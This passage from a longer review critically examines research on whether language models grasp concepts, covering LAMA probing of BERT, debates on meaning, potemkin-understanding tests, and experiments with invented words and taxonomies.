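The 65.7% overestimates BERT's knowledge, since nine tries at a limited list of answers will sometimes succeed by luck. The 29.5% underestimates it, because one awkward phrasing is enough to fail. Consistency alone isn't evidence of knowledge, since a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would be perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. All these figures come from BERT and its relatives. Current chatbots have been trained far more on questions in different wordings, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the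 effect in them.

### Matches that need no concept

Some questions in LAMA contain their own answers, such as those asking for the maker of the Apple Watch or the country of the Australian Senate. Poerner and colleagues found that the answer was part of the subject's name in 12% of the triples, and in 81% of those about manufacturers.

Names can also give subtler hints. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To remove questions that could be answered from such hints, the researchers prompted BERT for the languages, cities or countries associated with each part of a person's name. They dropped a question if the right answer was among the top three predictions.

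| Questions | BERT | Version that sees no names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Without answers in the name | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Also without suggestive personal names | 20.2% | 28.2% |

The last column is for a version of BERT that was given a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of the person's or thing's name. Its score hardly changed, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. The second filter is somewhat unfair to BERT because it relies on BERT's own associations and may remove facts that BERT also knew. But most of the drop came from the first filter, which doesn't have this problem.

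Category links have the same weakness. Someone who knows nothing about apple trees can tell from the name that they are trees, and models probably did something similar with the names of plant species.

Text around a question can also leak the answer. Cao and colleagues added relevant passages to LAMA's questions and found that the passages helped mainly when they contained the answer. Masking the answer didn't fully solve this, because BERT could often restore the masked word from the rest of the passage and then use it. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that unrelated details in the prompt leaked significantly into the answers of 13 leading models of the time.

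Worked examples had a different effect. Given "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about Steve Jobs, BERT became better at choosing the right type of answer, such as a place, but no better at picking the right place. The examples therefore added little to factual recall. The result is still mildly encouraging as a test of concepts, because telling places from other things is a simple case of sorting by category.

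Memorisation is the hardest explanation of agreement to exclude. LAMA's Wikidata facts come from T-REx, a dataset that pairs triples with Wikipedia summaries, and Wikipedia was most of BERT's training text. Many of the tested facts were therefore in sentences BERT had already processed. Recalling a sentence isn't a fault, since most people learned that whales are mammals by being told. They show that they have the concept when they infer that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk.

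### Controls for the competing explanations

Each of these explanations predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is wrong | People answer the same questions without seeing the key | They side with the model |
| Other answers are equally good | People judge the model's own answers | They accept answers that the graph lacks |
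| The wording is the obstacle | The model gets several phrasings of each question | It is right on some and wrong on others |
| The name gives the answer away | The test leaves out names that contain or suggest the answer | The score falls |
| The prompt favours common answers | The researcher hides the subject | The model's guesses barely change |
| The model has memorised the triple | The model has to draw a conclusion that its training text is unlikely to state | It recalls the single facts but misses the conclusion |

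Trying many prompts reduces the risk that poor wording hides a model's knowledge, but it increases the risk of finding a prompt that happens to suit the answer key. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts on a separate set of facts, so the prompts weren't tuned to the test items. This doesn't help if both sets have the same common answers, so the test also needs an even spread of answers like the one Cao and colleagues built.

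A graph's mistakes could help researchers detect whether a model is copying it. A model that agreed with Wikidata's mistaken claim that a city is a mathematical object would probably be repeating Wikidata or a text based on it. A model that rejected that claim but accepted that a city is a settlement would be disagreeing with the graph for a good reason. Researchers would need many such errors, confirmed by people, to tell copying from ordinary mistakes.

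The checks are most informative when combined. If a model gets a category link right in nine phrasings, when the concept's name doesn't give the answer away, and also draws the inferences that follow, memorised wording is unlikely to explain its answers. Whether the model understands the concept still depends partly on what understanding is. Researchers disagree about that, and comparing a model's answers with a graph can't settle the disagreement.

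### What the main positions would accept

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the words and marks themselves, and meaning as the link between those words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages so well that it can pass for one of the islanders. When the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

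On this view, even a perfect match with a graph would prove little. The node "dog" in ConceptNet is also a symbol, so the test only compares one arrangement of symbols with another. Better evidence would be success at a task that depends on the things the words stand for, such as choosing the right objects in a room.

A strong reply is that the people who wrote a text connected its words to the world. A person who has never seen a beagle can talk about beagles, because other people's use of the word ties it to the dogs. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model might refer to things in the same way, if it counts as part of the community that uses the words. Bender and Koller's argument is also only about systems trained on form alone. Many current models are trained on images too, so they are not a clean test of it.

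Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued instead, in 2022, that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, because they grasp how the idea relates to machines, motion and energy. A knowledge graph records relations among concepts, so on this account a model's agreement with a graph would be directly relevant to whether it understands them.

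Agreement with a graph would not be enough for Piantadosi and Hill, because the roles that matter to them are relations among a model's internal states. A model could give the graph's answers from memorised sentences without having states related in that way. On their view, it is therefore more important to decode category structure from those states, and especially to run experiments that alter them, than to measure the score on a fill-in test.

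The best objection is that relations alone may not determine what a concept is about. "Poodle, dog, mammal, animal" and "sonnet, poem, text, work" form chains of the same shape. A larger graph has many more relations, so fewer other sets of concepts could fit it, but its shape still doesn't determine which node stands for dogs. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a few concepts get their content from outside the network and the others get theirs from those few. That answer is sensible, but it gives up the claim that relations alone are enough, and it brings back Bender and Koller's question of where the content of those few concepts comes from.

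In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer accepted that there may be more than one kind of understanding. People rely on compact concepts and models of cause and effect, while a language model may draw on statistical patterns at a scale no person could manage. A mismatch with a human-made graph might then mean that the model organises things differently. The right test would show what each kind of understanding is good for and where it fails.

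WordNet is not the only proper way to sort the world, so a model that disagrees with it may have a different kind of understanding. But if matches and mismatches both count as understanding, no result could count against the model. Anyone who proposes a different kind of understanding therefore has to say in advance what it would lead the model to get right and wrong. For example, a model that sorts animals by habitat should consistently group whales with fish and be good at predicting where unfamiliar animals live.

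Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, rejects the demand for "deep structure" or grounded meaning because these standards come from contestable theories of language. Borchmann follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write and considered frequency of use its main organising principle. On this view, a model uses "justice" correctly if it has mastered the word's connections with "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words, and whether that amounts to human-like understanding is irrelevant, just as nobody asks whether a calculator understands addition.

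Borchmann gives graphs no special authority, because any taxonomy is somebody's summary of how people use words. On this view, if ConceptNet and ordinary writing disagree, a good model should follow the writing, and agreement with a graph is only indirect evidence that the model has learned how people use the words.

The weakness of this position is that it also relies on a theory, Mańczak's definition of language, which is as open to dispute as the definitions Borchmann rejects and suits systems that learn from text. The position also sets aside the distinction that the controls are meant to test. BERT tends to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog", which fits the frequencies of English well enough but makes the sentence false. Borchmann could fairly say that BERT had not learned the patterns for "not". But then a model would have to get the inferences right as well as the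 frequencies, and researchers would need much the same tests to check whether it does.

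## Whether models can use the concepts they can define

A researcher can test a model's inferences without a knowledge graph by asking the model to define a concept and then giving it a task that requires the concept. A teacher usually assumes that a student who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise and write one. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with words that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

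### Why an exam for people may fail for models

Their argument starts from why exams work for people. A teacher can't check whether a student would recognise every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every haiku.

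Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

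$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who gets every keystone question right must have the concept, but a model might hold an interpretation that no person would. For example, it might count syllables correctly but also accept any poem containing the word "autumn". No teacher would think to write a question that tests for this mistake, so the model could pass the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

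That "only if" is too strong. An exam can be valid even if models misunderstand concepts in strange ways, as long as no wrong interpretation a model might hold would lead it to answer every keystone question correctly. Nobody can establish this by argument alone, which is a good reason to measure what models do after they answer the keystone questions correctly.

The formal definition also does not allow for occasional mistakes. Under it, a poet who miscounts one syllable in a hundred haikus has an interpretation other than $f^*$. People would then have potemkins too, and a model's failures would be evidence of a missing concept only if the model failed more often, or in different ways, than people who pass the same keystone.

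### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly, in three tasks:

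- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generate:** write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance, for example by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. For classification, where guessing gives 50%, the researchers double the share so that guessing counts as 1:

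$$\text{classification rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got 27.5% of the questions wrong and 72.5% right. The rates for generating and editing are both 0.40 and are not doubled, so the models succeeded at each task 60% of the time. The table converts all the published rates into success rates.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
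|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% | 61% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 59% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 67% | 38% | 48% |
| Overall | 72.5% | 60% | 60% |

These averages combine very different results. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 classified 91% of the examples correctly, while Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task. Some of those tasks also required a good deal of calculation. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no one can do better without someone else doing worse). An economics student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get the count wrong.

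On the psychological biases, Claude made no errors in generating or editing but classified only 69% of the examples correctly. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was the majority vote of three psychologists. In one post, a 19-year-old is upset that his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The question is whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Careful readers could disagree about this, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion about the posts.

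### The missing human baseline

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these tasks. They argue that the tasks are not too hard for people, and they give examples of failures that they say a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of these failures are odd, such as the poem that didn't rhyme. But the researchers chose the examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples don't show how many of the other failures are equally odd.

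Using a single definition as the keystone is also a problem, because students can memorise definitions. The researchers accept this and note that a teacher may want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. They therefore simulated longer keystones, in which a model had to correctly define a concept and classify some examples, and then tested it on ten more questions about the concept. Longer keystones improved the results only modestly.

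This reply is weaker than it looks because the model had to get all ten questions right. If a model answers 95% of such questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). If it answers 72.5% correctly, it will do so about 4% of the time. A model can therefore score low on this measure and still have a fairly good grasp of the concept.

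A test that does include human scores is EWoK, which Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*. It doesn't ask for definitions. It tests whether a model can use a concept to match a short text with the more plausible of two contexts. Here is a made-up item of this kind:

| Context | Does "Dana locks it" fit? |
|---|---|
| Ben is trying to open the door, and Dana wants to help him. | No |
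| Ben is trying to open the door, and Dana wants to hinder him. | Yes |

Both contexts mention Ben, Dana and the door, so those words can't help a model choose between them. The model has to use either the difference between helping and hindering or, possibly, just an association between "hinder" and "lock".

EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas of everyday knowledge. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and collected 12,480 human measurements. Every model scored below people overall, and results varied drastically between areas. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the models' lower scores on EWoK, but the study doesn't show how people would do on the potemkin tasks. It also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

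### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may consistently apply the same wrong idea of it, or may apply different ideas on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to judge its own examples. A model contradicted itself if, for example, it wrote a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then denied that they were one. This test needs no answer key, but it can't detect an error that a model makes consistently, such as always giving haikus 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

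The incoherence score is twice the rate of contradiction, so that guessing again scores 1. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but the other seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.19.

The researchers conclude that the potemkins reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude much better than the other models. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time but failed 52% of its editing tasks, so most of those failures must have another cause, such as a wrong idea that it applies consistently or difficulty with the editing itself.

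A second automated test starts from MMLU, the 57-subject exam. When a model gets a question right, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades both versions in separate queries. A grade counts as a failure if the model rejects its own answer or accepts the altered one. On average, 31% of the grades are failures, which is again doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

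Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound. They reason that when a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grade is mistaken, and either mistake would show a misunderstanding. The test misses wrong answers that the model marks correct, so the true rate should be higher.

The paper's own example shows why this conclusion is hasty. Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people would be third cousins. It then graded that answer as incorrect. The answer was right, because the two people share great-great-grandparents, so Claude's only mistake was in the grading.

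The researchers would say, fairly in this case, that a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. But the grader was prompted to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so it could reject a right answer over a careless explanation. A model asked to introduce an error could also fail to do so, then correctly accept the "altered" answer, and this would count as a failure. Both can happen when the model understands the concept, so 0.62 is not a strict lower bound on conceptual errors. That figure is also double the share of unexpected grades that the researchers observed.

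The models also rank very differently on the two automated tests. Claude and GPT-4o were the most incoherent of the nine, but they had the lowest and third-lowest rates on the MMLU test. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 for incoherence and 0.66 on the MMLU test. If both tests measured how stable a model's concepts are, their results should have been more similar.

### Theorems that a model can recite

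In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute. They gave GPT-4o 140 multiple-choice exercises from a Chinese algebra textbook and examined those it failed because of conceptual errors. When asked, it usually described the concept behind each of these exercises correctly. For example, it could state the rational root theorem, which specifies what the numerator and denominator of a polynomial's fractional root must divide. But when an exercise swapped the numerator and denominator, it answered as though they were in the usual order.

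These cases show that a model can recite a theorem and misapply it. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers give no rate and asked the model to state the concept only after it had failed.

They also wrote 1,110 new questions about the textbook's concepts and tested three smaller models on them with the answer options in four orders. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% of the questions correctly in the original order but only 45.9% correctly in all four. Gao and colleagues take such drops as strong evidence that models rely on shallow rules.

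But getting four answers right is harder than getting one, even if order makes no difference. If Qwen had an independent 74.3% chance on each version, it would get all four right only about 30% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many attempts removes much of this random variation. With voting, Qwen fell from 87.0% to 76.0%, and OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each fell by about 25 points. These drops are still large, since a change in order shouldn't affect anyone who understands the question.

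Training on the concepts recovered part of the shortfall. Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the new questions. The version that worked best on the textbook exercises also trained the model to reason without a concept's description as it does with one. With no descriptions in the test prompts, Qwen2-Math-7B's accuracy on the exercises rose from 46.4% to 55.7%, or 13 more exercises out of 140. Training on the questions alone accounted for 6 of those 13. The concepts in the training questions came from the same textbook, so the result shows that the model learned to use that book's concepts somewhat better, though it still got 44% of the exercises wrong.

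### Definitions with a word missing

The models in the potemkin study wrote mostly correct definitions, but spotting a faulty definition is a different task. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models can tell a correct definition from a slightly altered one, using 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms. A program had deleted a phrase in about 58% of the altered versions and replaced words with related ones in the rest.

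| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% |

Most of the models rejected nearly everything, so their high scores on altered definitions are weak evidence of what they know. The average of the two columns is a fairer measure, since a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%. Opus 4.6 averages about 69% and GPT-5.2 without reasoning about 56%.

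The test may have made the models look worse than they are. The printed prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the researchers left the term out, a model had to guess which term was being defined, and rejecting the definition could be sensible. Ejaz and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-5.2's wrong rejections with reasoning turned on and found that in 62% of them, the model's criticism was accurate but its standard was too strict.

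Some of the altered definitions are also nearly right. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version omits the quoted words. GPT-5.2 accepted the altered version and included the missing idea in its explanation. Ejaz and colleagues count this as an error, but many engineers would probably read the altered definition the same way.

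The study is therefore weak evidence that the models lack the concepts, and it did not test whether they could apply them. It does show that the same model can seem knowledgeable or ignorant depending on whether a test contains mostly correct or mostly false statements. Ejaz and colleagues recommend giving a model the definitions it needs, but they did not test how much this would help.

### Reminding a model of what it has recognised

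In some tests, researchers can measure how much of a gap closes with help. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, did this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to answer three questions, each with two options:

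- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

The table shows accuracy on each question. With the reminder, the prompt for each of the other questions also includes the first question and the model's own answer to it.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
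|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

For Llama, the reminder closed about half of the gap between recognising that someone is unaware and predicting what that person will do, but only about a tenth of the gap on judgement. In the earlier SimpleToM work, the same kind of reminder raised GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%. A model that improves this much when it is shown its own earlier answer already had the information but wasn't using it.

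The near-perfect awareness scores need some caution, though, because every SimpleToM story is about something the character doesn't know. The right answer to the awareness question is therefore presumably always "No", and a model that answered "No" every time would score 100%. GPT-oss may have a preference for negative answers, since it almost always called the character's action unreasonable. Stories in which Mary can see the mould would test this.

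Saxena and colleagues also tried giving the models an answered behaviour question from a related story. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0% on behaviour but fell from 26.2% to 14.0% on judgement. If the example had taught it to take Mary's ignorance into account, both should have improved. It may instead have learned that the right action is the one an unaware person would take, which is a shortcut on this test. Adding brief training on the answered question to the reminder raised behaviour accuracy by a further 2 to 7 points. All three models are small, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in leading models.

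### Supplying the facts and how they apply

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and much larger models. A model can fail a hard exam question because it lacks a fact or because it can't apply the fact, and harder questions usually require both more knowledge and more skill in applying it. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote 287 Korean multiple-choice questions that rely on the same knowledge as existing ones but make it harder to apply.

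One original question describes an investigator who collects traces of fuel by hanging charcoal in the air above fire debris, and asks for the name of the method. The answer is adsorption, because the traces stick to the charcoal's surface. A harder version describes the charcoal only as "small black carbonaceous granules", so the reader has to infer that the condition for adsorption is met. The hardest version adds a hot water bath, droplets of water and a vial of solvent, each of which suggests a different method.

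Eight models answered the questions first with no added information, then with three relevant facts, and then with those facts and some statements about how they apply. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Question alone | With facts | With facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 31.7% | 68.3% | 80.5% |
| K-EXAONE | 46.7% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 71.1% | 84.7% | 90.2% |
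| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

With the facts, these models made 47% to 63% fewer errors, and with both kinds of help they made 66% to 81% fewer. Some of the second kind of help nearly gives the answer away. In the fire example, it included a statement that capture on an adsorbent counts as adsorption even if the investigator later moves the traces to a solvent.

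Kim and colleagues attribute most of the errors on the new questions to misapplied knowledge. GPT-5.4 classified the wrong answers of three Korean models and assigned 67% of their errors on the questions with a single hidden condition to this cause. But supplying the facts removed about three quarters of these models' errors on the same questions, so either GPT-5.4 misclassified many of the errors or the facts did more than fill gaps in knowledge. The second explanation is plausible, because three selected facts also indicate which parts of a model's knowledge are relevant, much as the reminder about Mary does.

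Limited evidence suggests that models score lower when concepts are harder to apply. Thirty of the original questions had both a version with a single hidden condition and one with competing rules. None of the eight models scored higher on the competing-rules version, but only A.X K1's drop, from 51.7% to 21.7%, was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both.

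GPT-6.1 Sol missed 23 of the 287 questions unaided, 12 with the facts and 6 with both kinds of help. Kim and colleagues had made the set hard by keeping only questions that a weaker OpenAI model got wrong. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write and check the questions, which may favour GPT-6.1 Sol. Even so, its unaided score of 92% gives reason to doubt that the potemkin rates of 2025 apply to the strongest models of late 2026. KLEAR doesn't ask models to define concepts or produce their own examples, so the direct way to update those rates would be to test current models on the original 32 concepts and give people the same tasks.

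## Experiments with invented words and unfamiliar material

KLEAR's exam questions were new, but they described real things, such as charcoal and fuel, so remembered wording could still have helped a model answer them. Researchers can rule this out by inventing the material. The word "ruper" means nothing in English, so a model can't have learned what a ruper does from ordinary text. If it still reaches a sensible conclusion about rupers, it must have used what the researchers told it.

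Tests with invented words still contain surface patterns, because researchers have to introduce each new word in sentences that have patterns of their own. How to interpret the results therefore depends on what a model could have picked up from those sentences.

### Eight invented things in a hidden taxonomy

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones tend to expect the same of sparrows, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this category-based property induction. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn to make the same kind of inference from next-token prediction alone.

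A program generated pronounceable names for eight things and made-up words for their properties, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The eight things formed a three-level tree. All eight shared two properties, the four in each half of the tree shared two more, and the two in each pair shared another two, so the members of a pair had six properties in common. No sentence named a category or stated that two things belonged together.

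One thing in the pair, say the bisder, also had a "probe" property that never appeared with its partner, the ruper. Each of the six things outside the pair had a property of its own too. The researchers compared how readily a model attributed the bisder's probe property to the ruper with how readily it attributed the other six properties to the ruper.

They mixed sentences about these things into the continued training of two families of open models: Pythia, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion. In each batch of 32 sequences, four contained invented facts and the rest came from the models' usual training text. The invented material made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. It was written in 30 sentence patterns. The test used 12, ten of them new, so a model could not do well just by completing familiar sentences.

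### The induction advantage

Sobotka and colleagues summarise each model's preference in one number:

$$\text{induction advantage} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\Big(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the ruper, $P$ is its partner's probe property, and $C$ is the set of six private properties from outside the pair. $F$ is the set of test sentence patterns, and $f(E)$ is one of those patterns with "ruper" filled in.

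Suppose a model gives the probe property a probability of 0.06 in one pattern and gives each of the six others 0.02. The difference between their natural logarithms is log 3, or about 1.10. In a second pattern the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.02, so the difference is log 2, or about 0.69. The induction advantage is the average of these differences, 0.90, which corresponds to a probability about 2.4 times as high for the partner's property as for one from elsewhere in the tree. An advantage of zero would mean that the log probabilities were equal on average.

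A clear preference for the partner's property emerged during training in the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the smaller OLMo 2. It also emerged, more slowly, in a Pythia run where the invented sentences made up only about 0.1% of the text.

For the control, the researchers removed the shared properties and kept the private ones. Nothing in the text then indicated which things went together, and the preference disappeared. The sound of the names can't explain the original result, because the names were still there.

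The models can't have remembered the ruper's probe property, since no training sentence stated it. But the ruper and the bisder had appeared with the same six properties, and a model that treats words alike when they appear in the same contexts would show the same preference. That could be how categories form, or it could be an indirect effect of surface patterns. The model may also have partly confused the two names, because only the probe property distinguished them in the training text. The induction advantage can't separate confusion from inference. Scores for things in the same half but different pairs, which share four properties, would have helped to separate them.

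Another experiment shows that the models could at least use the grouping for new facts. The researchers trained two models with about 1 billion parameters on the shared properties only, then introduced the private ones in a prompt. The models again favoured the partner's property. When a prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models followed the prompt if it contained enough examples.

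### The tree in the models' vectors

Sobotka and colleagues also examined the vectors that the models computed for the eight names. They measured how similar the vectors were, and a clustering program paired the most similar names, then paired the pairs. This method didn't require training a probe. Aspillaga and colleagues had trained one to find WordNet's categories, which left it unclear how much the probe had learned by itself.

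For the smaller OLMo 2, the resulting tree matched the true one exactly, and for the 160-million-parameter Pythia it came close. Neither model's vectors gave the right tree before training on the invented words. The program always builds a balanced tree, which guarantees the correct shape, but eight names can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so the exact match is unlikely to be luck. The published trees come from a single run of each model.

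### Larger models and lost evidence

With the same amount of invented text, larger models showed a weaker preference. The smallest Pythia had one of the strongest, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 7-billion one. The larger Pythia models also memorised the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models compress the facts into categories less because they have room to store each fact separately. However, the models also differed in learning rate, because each kept the rate from its original training.

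It is also unclear whether a good model should show this preference. The ruper appears in all 5,000 batches of invented text but is never described as having the probe property, chubbling bragely. Someone who had read that much about rupers might reasonably conclude that they don't chubble bragely. A weaker preference in a larger model could therefore fit the evidence better. Sobotka and colleagues treat the preference as correct because it follows the tree, but the models were learning to predict text in which rupers never have this property.

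More ordinary training before the researchers introduced the invented words generally strengthened the preference. But when they stopped adding invented sentences and continued with ordinary text, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps. In preliminary trials with sparser exposure, the models had failed to learn even the stated facts. These failures are a bigger concern for specialist concepts that appear only occasionally in training text than for concepts like dogs and mammals, which appear constantly.

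### Category membership or mere similarity

In the invented tree, things in the same category were also the most similar, so the experiment can't show whether the models relied on category membership or similarity. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) separated the two by combining real categories with an invented property. A typical question was whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. "Daxable" has no associations, so the answer has to come from how the model relates robins to birds.

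One experiment used 4,032 pairs. Half were true category links, and the other half paired a category with non-members, some similar to its members and some not. One of the two similarity measures was based on people choosing the odd one out of three objects. By that measure, a bee is more similar to a bird than a penguin is.

| Model | Answers that follow the category | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Successful interventions, mixed pairs | Successful interventions, misleading pairs |
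|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results. The models clearly used category membership, but similarity also influenced them. The correlations slightly overstate the influence of similarity, because members of a category tend to resemble it anyway. Better evidence is that the models leaned further towards "yes" for more similar pairs even when members and non-members were analysed separately.

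The last two columns show the results of changing the model's internal state. The researchers searched for the part of a vector that records whether the second thing is a kind of the first. They then transferred that part from one question to another, for example from one about birds and orchids to one about birds and robins. If they had found the right part, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". As a check, they ran the same search with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and it always worked less well.

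This evidence comes much closer than the probing studies to showing that a model uses the category links it has recorded. Success fell by 17 or 18 points on misleading pairs, where members seem unlike the category and outsiders seem like it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled inside the models. The extent depends on how similarity is measured, since the drop was only 3 to 5 points with their other measure, which was based on how word senses appear in text.

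People don't reason purely by category either. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even when they agree that penguins are birds. This may not be an error, because "birds are daxable" could be a generalization with exceptions, like "birds fly", which is true although penguins don't. A model's sensitivity to similarity is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a concept. It would be stronger evidence if the model called bees daxable because birds are.

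### WordNet in gibberish

In *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?*, Mai, Chu and Paulheim (2024) kept WordNet's real categories but replaced their names with invented words. "Macaron" became "twiglomptoroa", and "confection" became "becsverdecoroal" wherever it occurred in a definition. Words from outside the chosen topic, such as "egg white" and "almond", stayed in English. The models received two terms with their definitions and had to judge whether the first was a subclass of the second.

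The table gives F1, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, for the 244 concepts related to sweets.

| Model | English terms | Gibberish terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.945 | 0.566 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.940 | 0.446 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.898 | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.750 | 0.444 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.598 | 0.574 |

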